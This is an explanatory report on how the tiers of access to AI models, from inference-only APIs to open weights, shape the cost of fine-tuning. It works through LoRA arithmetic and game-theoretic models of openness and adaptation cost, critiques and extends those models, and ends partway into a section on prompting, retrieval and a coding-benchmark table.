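# Restricted access to AI models and the cost of fine-tuning them

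## What access to a model means and what it costs to adapt one

Access to an AI model means what people outside the organisation that trained it can do with it. Some developers only let outsiders type a question and read the answer, while others publish the entire model for anyone to copy. Several commercial arrangements lie in between. The choice among them matters because very few organisations can build a leading model themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing one from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Nearly everyone else adapts a model that somebody else has trained. A hospital might adapt one to write better summaries of X-ray reports, and a fraudster might adapt one to write more convincing phishing emails. The organisation that trains the general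 model and sets the terms of access is the upstream developer. Anyone who adapts that model to a task, whether beneficial or harmful, is a downstream developer.

Less access generally makes adapting a model more expensive. In one economic model, an "openness index" runs from 0 for an unreleased AI model to 1 for a fully open one, and the cost of adaptation rises without limit as the index approaches 0. Whether real costs follow this pattern depends on what adapting a model involves and who pays for each part of the work.

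### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers train the network by feeding it examples, measuring how far its output falls from the desired one, and adjusting the weights to reduce the error. The first and largest round of training, called pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and, according to Bengio and colleagues, occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has a copy can run the model or continue training it.

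Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset chosen to change what the model does. For example, a developer might continue training a general model on a large collection of radiological images. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples that a stronger model generated. The developer may supply correct answers for the model to imitate, or may use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

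Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each new task produces another file as large as the original. For GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, that came to 350 gigabytes per task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a much cheaper way. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes such a matrix, *W*₀, and adds to it the product of two thin ones:

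*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

If *W*₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns. The number *r*, the rank, is small, and training changes only *B* and *A*. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16 the count goes as follows:

- full fine-tuning: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 trained numbers
- LoRA: (4,096 × 16) + (16 × 4,096) = 131,072 trained numbers

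Together, *A* and *B* contain one number for every 128 in the original matrix. Their product *BA* is still a full 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so every original weight can shift, but only in patterns built from the sixteen columns of *B* and the sixteen rows of *A*. *B* starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. Hu and colleagues adapted only two kinds of matrix in GPT-3, at rank 4, and cut the saved file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

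Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, part of the documentation for a fine-tuning service, reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning and on small-to-medium datasets of worked answers, but learns less efficiently when the dataset is too large for the added weights. As a rough rule, it recommends at least as many trained numbers as there are tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answers. A model with 200 matrices of the size above would have about 26 million trained numbers at rank 16, enough for a dataset with about that many answer tokens. Many specialised datasets are far smaller.

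The added weights, known as a LoRA adapter, take up 35 megabytes and work only on top of the 350-gigabyte model. A company that hosts a closed model can therefore serve a hundred customised versions from about 354 gigabytes of storage, instead of the 35 terabytes that a hundred full copies would take. A customer who obtained the adapter file would still need the owner's permission to run it on the full model.

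### Four tiers of access

Other researchers had already described openness as a spectrum. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) looked at systems from 2018 to 2022 and divided that spectrum into six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access through an application programming interface (API, which lets other software send requests), downloadable, and fully open. Bengio and colleagues use a later version with seven levels: fully closed models (Google's Flamingo), hosted access through a particular app (Midjourney v7), API access to the model (Claude 4), API access to fine-tuning (GPT-5), downloadable weights (Llama 4, DeepSeek R1), weights with data and code under use restrictions (BLOOM), and weights, data and code without those restrictions.

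For someone who wants to adapt a model, most of these distinctions amount to whether outsiders can train it and whether they get the weights. That leaves four tiers of access above the fully closed model.

An **inference-only API** lets the user run a finished model by sending prompts and seeing answers, sometimes with the numerical scores behind them. The user can change the prompt, the accompanying documents and the surrounding software, and keeps all of these along with any answers collected. The owner keeps the weights and can alter or end the service. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives June 15, 2026 as the retirement date of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on its own API, where requests to them now fail; newer Claude models have replaced them in the same tier. In an API version dated October 21, 2026, Anthropic also removed "temperature" and two related controls over the randomness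 of the model's word choice, and advised customers to steer the model by prompting.

With a **fine-tuning API**, the customer uploads a dataset, the owner or a cloud partner trains the model on it, and the customer sends prompts to the tuned model. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) describes how Amazon makes a separate copy of the model, trains it, and lets only that customer use it. The customer never sees the weights that the training changes, and keeps only the dataset and the experience of having tuned the model once.

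The examples for this tier are the most out of date. OpenAI is closing self-serve fine-tuning in stages, according to its *Deprecations*. On May 7, 2026 it stopped accepting new organisations, and on July 2 it shut out those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. Remaining customers can start new training jobs until January 6, 2027. Tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base model, and the original GPT-5 leaves the API on December 11, 2026. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI models through its own cloud, still announced a gated form of reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 in May 2026. Anthropic has long had few models available for fine-tuning. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. Google is a better current example, since fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally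 available on November 20, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*.

**Gated weights.** The user downloads the weights after the developer approves a request or the user accepts terms. The user can then inspect every weight, train the model on any data, and keep both the original and the altered version. The developer can refuse later downloads but cannot delete copies already downloaded. Solaiman treats gating as a separate choice that can apply to both hosted and downloadable models. She calls it unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloads, because approved researchers can pass the files to colleagues, but still counts it as a barrier. She also notes that a developer may have little time before weights leak. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked twelve days later.

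**Open weights.** Anyone can download the model and then inspect, change and keep it. Llama 4 and DeepSeek R1 are still examples, because downloaded copies do not expire. Open weights can come with conditions, such as the limits on use in Meta's Llama licences. Many developers also withhold the training data and code, which would help outsiders understand what they are adapting. Users who run their own copy don't get the fixes that a host makes for everyone at once, so they keep the old copy's flaws until they replace it.

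### The downstream developer's bill

Adapting a model costs more than the computing time for a training run. The total cost has six parts, and access to the model raises some and lowers others.

| Part of the bill | Inference-only API | Fine-tuning API | Gated weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Lowest: examples for prompts and for testing | A training set that the owner will accept | A training set of the developer's choice | As for gated weights |
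| Computing | Included in the price of each request | Included in the owner's fees | Developer buys or rents it | Developer buys or rents it |
| Skilled staff | Prompt writing, software, testing | The same, plus preparing data | The same, plus training and running models | As for gated weights |
| Price of access | A charge on every use | Charges for training and use | Time and paperwork for approval; licence terms | Licence terms, if any |
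| Hosting | Owner's responsibility | Owner's responsibility | Developer's responsibility | Developer's responsibility |
| Risk of withdrawal | High | Highest: the base model or the training service may go | Low after download | Lowest |

Developers who hold a model's weights avoid the owner's charges and most of the risk that the owner will withdraw the model, but they must pay for machines and people to run them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) makes this point by separating release from access, because a model can be free to download and still out of reach for anyone without the hardware. It calculates that Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta, needs at least 810 gigabytes of chip memory to run at its original precision and 3.25 terabytes for full fine-tuning. Machines of that size cost about the same whether they answer ten questions a day or a million,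 while an API customer pays by use. A small downstream developer may well spend less on a closed model than on an open one, which a single scale from closed to open does not show.

Weights do give their holder more ways to cut costs. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) lists several. Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits, reduces memory use, and one method that combined it with LoRA cut the memory for fine-tuning fifteenfold. Groups can also split the work. One team tunes a model for a language, another tunes the same base model for a task, and someone merges the two sets of changes to get a model that does the task in that language. This can lower each participant's cost even if it raises the total. It requires sharing weights, so customers of an API cannot do it unless the model's owner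 offers it as a service. Teams at any tier of access can use one method on the list, which is to have another model write training examples. When the paper was written, researchers disagreed about how much such examples improved a model beyond its surface style.

The risk that a model will be withdrawn is the easiest cost to leave out of a budget. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic at least 60 days. Judging by the dates in their names, Claude Opus 4 was about thirteen months old when it was retired, and GPT-5 will be about sixteen months old. Someone who only writes prompts then has to test them again on the successor, but someone who has tuned the model can lose that work. In the forum post *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, one customer was running tuned versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro in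 a commercial product. The shutdown was scheduled for June 17, 2026, and at that point Google did not allow fine-tuning on any of its newer models. A $10,000 tuning project costs $5,000 a year if it lasts two years, but $10,000 a year if the base model is withdrawn after one. How long customers can keep tuning a model also depends on the host. In February 2026 a Microsoft employee, davevoutila (2026), told existing customers in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that they could continue training two older OpenAI models on Microsoft's platform.

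### Forbidding, charging more and sending people elsewhere

An upstream developer who restricts access to a model may forbid an improvement, make it more expensive, or shift it to another model. These effects are easy to confuse because all three look like a refusal from the upstream developer's side.

Suppose a firm could earn $100,000 from a better contract-checking tool built on its preferred model. With access to the weights, the work would cost $20,000, leaving $80,000. If the owner offers only a fine-tuning API, and fees and extra testing bring the cost to $60,000, the firm still goes ahead but clears $40,000. If the owner allows no training at all and prompting cannot do the job, the cost of the improvement on that model is infinite, in the sense that no payment buys it. But the firm may have an outside option, which is another way to reach the same result. If a tool built on a rival's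 weaker open model would earn only $60,000 and cost $30,000 to tune, the firm clears $30,000. That is $50,000 less than it would have cleared with the preferred model's weights. The improvement fails to happen only if every outside option costs more than it brings in.

The same calculation applies to a fraudster, except that hindering the fraudster is a benefit. A restriction does some harm if it pushes a hospital to a worse model, but little good if it pushes a criminal to an equally good one. Restrictions also differ in strength. A licence can forbid a use that someone is still able to carry out, while an owner who keeps the weights private removes that ability. Even when the owner bars all training, users can still write better prompts, which may deliver part of the gain.

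Adapting a particular closed model can be impossible at any price, even when the same improvement can be made another way at modest cost. For a given improvement and tier of access, does restriction rule out every affordable way to make the improvement, or does it change only the price, the size of the gain and which model is used?

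## The formula in which the cost of fine-tuning becomes infinite

The claim that adaptation costs grow without limit as access shrinks comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people decide. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) examines how legal definitions of "open source" would affect what AI companies release and what others then build on it. The analysis required a cost for improving a model at every level of openness, and the researchers chose a formula that divides by the openness index. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, published the paper as *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*.

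### The game before openness

Three of the four authors had already built a simpler game. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, have two players, a "generalist" who builds a general-purpose technology and a "specialist" who adapts it to one field. They are the upstream and the downstream developer, and they move in this order:

1. The two bargain over δ (delta), the share of the final revenue that will go to the upstream developer.
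2. The upstream developer pays to bring the technology to a performance level α₀.
3. The downstream developer pays to raise performance from α₀ to α₁ and sells the result.

Revenue equals α₁, so each unit of performance brings in one unit of money. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the upstream developer gets 80% of the revenue. It builds a technology with performance 21, the downstream developer raises that to 25, and they split the revenue of 25 into 20 and 5. Each then subtracts its own costs. The developers agree on the split before building anything because neither wants to spend money before knowing its share.

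In the version that Laufer and colleagues solve most fully, the downstream developer's cost is a constant times the square of the improvement in performance, (α₁ − α₀)², so doubling the improvement quadruples the cost. "Fine-tuning" in this literature means any costly work that raises performance in a particular field, whether or not it changes a model's weights. Laufer and colleagues suggest that some of their results also hold for cloud computing and 3D printing.

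Laufer and colleagues also sort downstream developers into three types. Contributors improve the technology before selling it, free-riders sell it as it is, and abstainers turn down the deal. They classify a developer by asking whether its share of the revenue would exceed its costs if it adopted the technology without improving it, and whether a first small improvement would then bring in more than it costs. A developer contributes if both are true, free-rides if only the first is true, and abstains if neither is true. If only the second is true, the developer might contribute or abstain, depending on whether some larger improvement would recover the loss from adopting the technology.

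### Adding openness to the cost

Qiu and colleagues take the starting performance α₀ as given and let the upstream developer choose how open to make the model. A regulator first announces how open a model must be to count as open source. The two developers bargain over δ, the upstream developer picks the openness index ω (omega), and the downstream developer decides whether to adopt the model and how far to improve it. The downstream developer's cost is

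(α₁ − α₀)²/ω + cα₁ω

where

- α₀ is the model's performance when the downstream developer gets it;
- α₁ is its performance after the downstream developer's work, which cannot be lower than α₀;
- ω is the openness index, from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (fully open);
- c is the average cost of running the model for each unit of performance, as a fraction of the revenue which that unit brings in. The paper prints it with ω as a subscript, but it is a constant.

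The first term, (α₁ − α₀)²/ω, is the cost of the improvement. It is the quadratic cost from the earlier game, divided by ω. The paper's justification for the division is that a more open model comes with fewer charges for adopting and improving it. The second term, cα₁ω, is the cost of hosting, which rises with openness because people who download a model have to run it themselves. The upstream developer pays the rest of the hosting cost, cα₁(1 − ω), so the two shares add up to cα₁.

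Openness also changes how the players divide the revenue. The downstream developer keeps a fraction 1 − δ(1 − ω) of it. If the model is fully open, the downstream developer keeps all the revenue, because the upstream developer can no longer charge for use. Its share falls to nearly 1 − δ, the share it got in the bargain, when the model is almost closed.

If a downstream developer wants to raise performance by 0.45, the improvement costs 0.45², or about 0.20, with a fully open model. It costs ten times as much at ω = 0.1 and a hundred times as much at ω = 0.01. The cost of any improvement, however small, grows without limit as ω approaches zero, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that it becomes "impossible to fine-tune or improve a model with severely restricted access". At ω = 0, the formula would require dividing by zero. In that case, which they treat separately, the upstream developer has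 not released the model and the downstream developer gets nothing.

### How much improvement the developer chooses

A downstream developer in this game doesn't have to buy an improvement of 0.45. It can choose any amount, and the amount it chooses depends on openness. Its profit is its share of the revenue minus both costs:

profit = (1 − δ(1 − ω))α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

Revenue and hosting are both proportional to α₁, so a single number can combine them:

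k = 1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω

This is what the downstream developer has left from each unit of performance after paying the upstream developer's share and its own hosting. If *x* is the improvement, α₁ − α₀, then

profit = kα₀ + k*x* − *x*²/ω

The first part, kα₀, is the income from selling the model unimproved. Beyond that, a slightly larger improvement brings in k per unit and costs 2*x*/ω per unit. The developer goes on improving until the two are equal, which happens at

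*x* = ωk/2

At that point the improvement has cost ωk²/4 and brought in ωk²/2, a net gain of ωk²/4.

Take a model with starting performance α₀ = 1, an even split of revenue (δ = 0.5) and hosting costs of a tenth of revenue (c = 0.1). Then k = 0.5 + 0.4ω, and the formula gives these results:

| Openness ω | Cost of a fixed improvement of 0.45 | Improvement the developer chooses | Amount it spends on that | Its total profit |
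|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.175 | 0.061 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.027 | 0.0073 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.50 |

If one unit stands for $1 million, the fixed improvement costs about $200,000 with a fully open model and about $20 million at ω = 0.01. At ω = 0.01, the developer instead spends about $600 on a trivial improvement and earns roughly $500,000 from a model that is almost unchanged. Anyone who looked only at the developer's accounts would see that spending on fine-tuning had fallen almost to zero and might conclude that fine-tuning had become cheap.

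In the earlier game, too, the chosen improvement shrinks towards zero as the cost constant grows, because it equals (1 − δ) divided by twice that constant. Laufer and colleagues found that under three standard bargaining rules, the players still share revenue when one side's costs are vastly higher than the other's. A prohibitive cost stops adaptation, but the technology can still reach the market.

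The remaining profit of 0.50 depends on the numbers chosen for δ and α₀. As ω approaches zero, profit approaches (1 − δ)α₀. A downstream developer that had to give up 90% of its revenue would be left with about 0.1. If the unimproved model were useless for the task, so that α₀ = 0, profit would fall from 0.20 at full openness to 0.0006 at ω = 0.01. The developer would still choose the same improvement at any given ω, because α₀ does not appear in *x* = ωk/2. A restriction can therefore eliminate nearly all the profit of a firm that needs fine-tuning to get any result, while doing much less harm to a firm whose model can already handle most of the task.

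Two cases that Qiu and colleagues solved on a computer show the same dependence. Both have hosting costs of 0.01 and no regulation, and the upstream developer keeps the model almost closed. With a starting performance of 1, final performance is still 1 after rounding, and the downstream developer earns 0.491. With a starting performance of 0.1, the downstream developer raises performance to 0.102 and earns 0.049. Bargaining determines δ in these cases, whereas the table above holds it at 0.5 to isolate the effect of openness.

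The developer can shift smoothly to smaller improvements only if small improvements are also worth something. In the game, a hundredth of an improvement in performance always brings in a hundredth of the revenue. But a hospital may have no use for a tool that summarises X-ray reports slightly better than before if its doctors would only trust one that met a much higher standard. For an improvement that is useful only if achieved in full, the same formula gives a cut-off. The developer goes ahead if k*x* is at least *x*²/ω, which means that *x* is at most ωk. With the numbers above, an all-or-nothing improvement of 0.45 stops being worthwhile when ω falls below about 0.61. The cut-off is about 0.18 for an improvement of 0.1 and about 0.02 for one of 0.01. Read this way, the paper's conclusion holds for any particular target, since a rational developer gives it up at some level of restriction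 above zero.

### When the developer turns the model down

A downstream developer that makes no improvement earns kα₀, and one that refuses the deal earns nothing. It therefore takes part as long as k is not negative:

1 − δ + δω − cω ≥ 0

The left side changes linearly from 1 − δ at ω = 0 to 1 − c at ω = 1. Because δ is a share, 1 − δ cannot be negative, so the left side can fall below zero only if c is greater than 1, meaning that running the model costs more than all the revenue it brings in. For instance, with c = 1.5 and δ = 0.5, the condition becomes 0.5 − ω ≥ 0, and the developer abstains whenever ω exceeds 0.5.

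Abstention is thus a problem with very open models in this game. A small firm that cannot afford the machines to run a large open model could still use a closed one that someone else hosts. Restriction drives a downstream developer away only when ω is exactly 0. Profit then drops abruptly from about 0.50 to zero, because the developer can no longer use or improve the model.

The paper also writes the condition for taking part as ω ≤ (1 − δ)/(c − δ), which is correct only if c is greater than δ. If c is less than δ, dividing both sides by c − δ should reverse the inequality, because c − δ is negative. With δ = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the ratio is −1.25, so under the printed condition every downstream developer would refuse every model. The error does not seem to affect the solved cases, since in some of them c is far below δ and the downstream developer takes part.

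Laufer and colleagues classify downstream developers by asking whether adopting the model is profitable and whether a first small improvement is profitable. With this cost function, the two questions have the same answer. Adoption is profitable if k is positive, and so is a first small improvement, because the cost of improvement starts at zero and rises slowly. Everyone who adopts the model therefore also improves it, if only by an amount too small to notice, and there are no free-riders. Real customers often use a hosted model without changing it, so the formula omits whatever stops them from improving it.

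### Adding a fixed cost

One candidate is a cost that a developer must pay to fine-tune at all, however small the improvement. The developer has to assemble a dataset, find someone who knows how to train a model, and build tests to check whether the new version is better. Qiu and colleagues include no such cost, so adding one, F, extends their game.

Fine-tuning brings a net gain of ωk²/4 before the fixed cost, so the developer fine-tunes only if

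ωk²/4 > F

and otherwise sells the model unimproved. With the same numbers as before and F = 0.01, the two sides are equal at ω ≈ 0.13. Just above that point the developer improves the model by about 0.036, and just below it by nothing. The table gives the cut-off for other fixed costs.

| Fixed cost F | Developer fine-tunes only if ω is above |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.016 |
| 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.44 |
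| More than 0.2025 | Never, even with a fully open model |

A fixed cost of 0.01 is about 5% of what the developer spends on improving a fully open model, so it would hardly affect the decision to fine-tune one. At ω = 0.1, the same fixed cost exceeds the net gain from fine-tuning, which is 0.0073. Restriction therefore ends fine-tuning well before the cost becomes infinite.

Laufer and colleagues also discuss fixed costs, but theirs fall on everyone who adopts the technology, so they can make a developer abstain. F falls only on those who fine-tune, so it turns contributors into free-riders. Their test of whether a first small improvement pays would also be unreliable here, because a tiny improvement never covers F, even when a larger one would.

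F probably also varies with the kind of access, since customers of a fine-tuning API do not have to set up machines and training software. More restricted access can therefore have a lower fixed cost, and a small firm might fine-tune a model through an API when it would not do so if it had to work with the weights itself.

### Adding another way to reach the same result

In both papers, only one upstream model is available. Laufer and colleagues give each player a payoff of zero if the bargain fails, unless they specify otherwise. Qiu and colleagues give the downstream developer zero if the upstream developer does not release the model. A downstream developer with an outside option would get more than zero. Qiu and colleagues leave competition among several developers to future work, so the condition that follows is another extension, not one of their results.

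Suppose that an improvement is worth V to the downstream developer, and that it can reach the same result by several routes with total costs C₁, C₂ and so on. The developer takes the cheapest route, and restriction blocks the improvement only if

V < the smallest of C₁, C₂, ...

Suppose an improvement of 0.45 is worth 0.40 to the developer, however it is achieved. Leaving hosting aside, fine-tuning the preferred model costs 0.2025/ω, and fine-tuning a rival's model to the same standard costs 0.30. As the preferred model's owner restricts access, ω falls and the cost of fine-tuning that model rises from 0.20, reaching 0.30 at ω ≈ 0.68. Below that point, the developer uses the rival's model and pays 0.30, however close ω gets to zero, so the restriction adds at most about 0.10 to the developer's costs.

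If the rival's model costs 0.50 to fine-tune, the developer will not use it, since the result is worth only 0.40. As ω falls, the developer stays with its preferred model until fine-tuning that model also costs more than 0.40, at ω ≈ 0.51, and then gives up the improvement. An upstream developer that cuts ω from 1 to 0.1 therefore adds 0.10 to the cost if the rival's model is worth fine-tuning, and prevents the improvement if it is not. Which of these happens depends on the price of fine-tuning the rival's model, which the upstream developer does not set. When the routes lead to results of different quality, the developer compares value minus cost for each, as the firm with the contract-checking tool did when it settled for a weaker model.

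Restricting one model may also change the price of adapting another. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a game with two periods. A downstream developer starts with an established supplier's model and can switch to a newcomer's in the second period. Whatever the established supplier has published, such as configurations and adaptation tools, also makes the newcomer's model cheaper to adapt, because the developer can reuse part of its earlier work. In their formula the cost of adapting the newcomer's model is proportional to

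1/((1 + the established model's openness)(1 + the newcomer's openness))

If the newcomer's openness is 1, this factor is one third when the established model's openness was 0.5 and one half when it was 0, so going from half open to closed makes the newcomer 50% more expensive to adapt. The costs C₁ and C₂ are therefore linked, and an outside option may cost more after a restriction than it seemed to before. Xu and colleagues assume this link rather than estimate it, and test what happens when it is weaker.

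### Where the shape of the curve comes from

Qiu and colleagues did not fit the factor 1/ω to data. Their reason for choosing it, that more open models carry fewer charges, would justify any cost function that falls as openness rises. They say that their functions are only some of the possible forms. The choice has little effect when the index is near 1 but a large effect when it is near 0, where 1/ω grows without limit.

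Xu and colleagues chose another form. For the first period, they set the cost of adapting a model to a given quality Q at

cQ²/(1 + η)

Here η (eta) is their openness index, and c scales the cost of adaptation instead of hosting. At η = 0 the cost is cQ², which is finite. The next table sets both formulas to 1 at an index of 1 and shows how the cost of a fixed result rises as the index falls.

| Openness index | Qiu and colleagues, 1/ω | Xu and colleagues, 2/(1 + η) |
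|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.82 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.98 |
| 0 | No finite value | 2 |

Under the second formula, closing a model completely doubles the cost of a given result. Other things equal, the amount of adaptation that the developer chooses falls by half rather than to zero. The two formulas are more alike than they look in the table. As η goes from 0 to 1, (1 + η)/2 goes from 0.5 to 1, and the cost is proportional to 1 divided by that quantity. The formula of Xu and colleagues is therefore the 1/ω curve without the lower half of the scale. Whether the cost becomes infinite depends only on whether the bottom of the scale means zero access or some minimum that every customer gets.

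Whether a finite or an infinite cost makes sense depends on the kind of work. Xu and colleagues use "fine-tuning" for any costly adaptation, including better prompts, looking up documents for the model to read, and software that lets it use tools. Customers of an inference-only API can do all of that, so a finite cost is reasonable for them. An infinite cost is a fair description for a customer who needs to change the weights.

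Neither paper assigns numbers to actual tiers of access. Qiu and colleagues place the same seven levels as Bengio and colleagues on a line from 0 to 1, but they give values only to the two ends. If the levels were evenly spaced, an inference-only API would be at about 0.33 and a fine-tuning API at 0.5. Fine-tuning would then cost three times as much through the inference-only API as with a fully open model, and twice as much through the fine-tuning API. The factor of three is plainly wrong for training the weights, because an inference-only API doesn't allow it. Different spacing would give different factors, and the paper gives no reason to prefer one spacing over another. Access also changes in steps, at least in research, where five of eight kinds of use require the weights, according to CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a review of how researchers use AI models.

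Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, come nearest to a measurement. They counted how many developers built on each of 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI in each month from July 2023 to October 2025, using data from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They scored each model at 0, 0.5 or 1 on six aspects of openness: weights, licence, data, architecture, fine-tuning and the freedom to run the model independently. The average of the six was its index. They then estimated how the index affects the number of developers who adopt a model, relative to the number who use none of the models in the sample. The effect on the logarithm of that ratio is

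6.453 − 14.923 × quality

where quality is a benchmark score that reaches 0.575 for the best model in the sample. At the median quality of 0.169, raising the openness index by 0.1 raises the ratio by about 48%. For the best model it lowers the ratio by about 19%, and the effect changes sign at a quality of about 0.43.

This supports the idea that openness usually makes a model more attractive to build on, but only for weaker models. Jamison and Yu suggest that this is because better models need more computing power than many developers can provide themselves, but they do not claim to have shown it. The hosting term cα₁ω is consistent with this explanation, since it grows with both performance and openness.

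The data provide very little evidence about the shape of the cost curve. They measure adoption, and a developer may adopt a model for many reasons besides a low cost of adaptation. All the models in the sample are open, with an average index of 0.76 and a minimum of 0.166. As ω falls from 1 to that minimum, the factor 1/ω rises only from 1 to about 6. The claim of impossibility rests on the range where the factor rises from there to infinity, and the sample has no observations in that range.

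### Price, permission and the technical ability to train

A single index also combines several things that an owner can change separately. *Unbundling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) distinguishes eight layers: computing power, data, source code, weights, system prompts (a provider's standing instructions to its model), operational control and records, the application layer and the human layer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Calibrating Openness in AI* (2025) uses three axes: what a developer publishes, what others may do with it, and how the developer organises production and maintenance. A model can score high on one axis and low on another. For example, an owner can withhold permission in the licence without making fine-tuning any harder, or lower the API price without letting anyone train the model.

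In the formula of Qiu and colleagues, ω determines at least three things: how hard the improvement is, how much revenue the upstream developer takes, and who pays for hosting. In the worked example, the downstream developer's profit falls by about 0.60 when ω drops from 1 to 0.01. Of that, 0.20 is the lost net gain from fine-tuning. The other 0.40 is lower income from the unimproved model, because the upstream developer takes a larger share of the revenue and the saving on hosting makes up for only part of it. This second loss, about two thirds of the total, would occur even if fine-tuning had never been worthwhile for anyone.

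The larger share also discourages improvement. If an owner could make fine-tuning ten times as hard without changing anything else, the developer would choose an improvement of 0.045. At ω = 0.1 the full formula gives 0.027, because the developer keeps less of what each improvement brings in. An owner could restrict its model technically and charge less, or open it and charge more, but no single value of ω describes either policy. Xu and colleagues remove part of this difficulty by making the fee a separate choice, but their openness index still combines weights, documentation, tools, stable interfaces and licence terms. Qiu and colleagues say that an index with several dimensions might be better.

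They also point out that their analysis treats more openness and better performance as generally good, while a regulator would have to consider safety risks. The payoffs include revenue, costs, the upstream developer's reputation and a penalty for not meeting the open-source standard, but no effects on people outside the bargain. In this game, a fraudster who fine-tunes a model to write phishing emails is a specialist like any other, and a restriction that stops the fraud counts as a loss.

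Adding the victims' losses to the payoffs would not be enough to judge a restriction, because its effect also depends on where the danger comes from. At ω = 0.01, the formula leaves almost no improvement from fine-tuning but the full starting performance of 1. The restriction therefore removes nearly all of the danger if it comes from what fine-tuning adds, but almost none if the released model is already good enough for the fraud. In that case, the fraudster only has to hand over a larger share of the proceeds, assuming the upstream developer could collect it.

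## Inference-only access: what can be improved without training the model

Customers of an inference-only API cannot train the model, and more customers will be in that position as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service. They can change the prompt or the surrounding software, which costs little. They can also train a different model on the answers they collect, a technique known as distillation. By 2026, distillation had become a subject of dispute between the United States and China.

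### Changing what the model reads

A language model generates each token based on all the text before it, so a different prompt produces different output from the same weights. The simplest way to use this is to put worked examples in the prompt. A hospital that wants plain-language summaries of X-ray reports can supply twenty old reports, each followed by a doctor-approved summary, and then add the new report. The model then follows the examples to write the next summary. The examples affect only that request, so the hospital has to send them again every time.

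Putting examples in the prompt avoids the fixed cost of fine-tuning but adds a charge to every use, so it is cheap at low volume and expensive at high volume. Suppose the twenty examples take up 10,000 tokens and the owner charges $2 per million input tokens. They add two cents to each summary, or $20 a month for 1,000 summaries and $20,000 a month for a million. If the hospital could instead spend $20,000 once on fine-tuning, it would recover the money in a month at the higher volume and in about 83 years at the lower one. Many providers discount repeated text, which would lengthen both periods.

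Retrieval suits facts that are too numerous to fit in the prompt or that change often. The developer splits its documents into passages and uses a small model to turn each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers and adds them to the prompt. A hospital can update a guideline by replacing a file, whereas a fine-tuned model would need more training. Retrieval fails if the search misses the right passage, and it is better at adding information than at improving skill. A model that reasons badly about drug interactions may still do so when the prompt contains the right passage.

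A developer can give a model tools, such as a calculator or a program that runs code, by describing them in the prompt. The model replies with a request to use one, the developer's software carries out the request and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues. Agent software repeats this cycle, so a model can write a program, run its tests, read the errors and try again. Chan and colleagues cite an argument by Davidson and others that tools and surrounding software can add significant capability while using little computing compared with pre-training. Letting a model write out more intermediate steps before it answers also helps, and Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science.

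### What training adds on top

Programming is a task where training still adds a good deal. Cognition, a company that sells an AI software engineer, took Kimi K2.7, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, compare the result with its starting point and with closed models on tests of programming with tools:

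| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 30.1% | 72.7% |
| SWE-1.7 (Kimi K2.7 after Cognition's training) | 42.3% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 43.0% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 46.5% | 86.9% |

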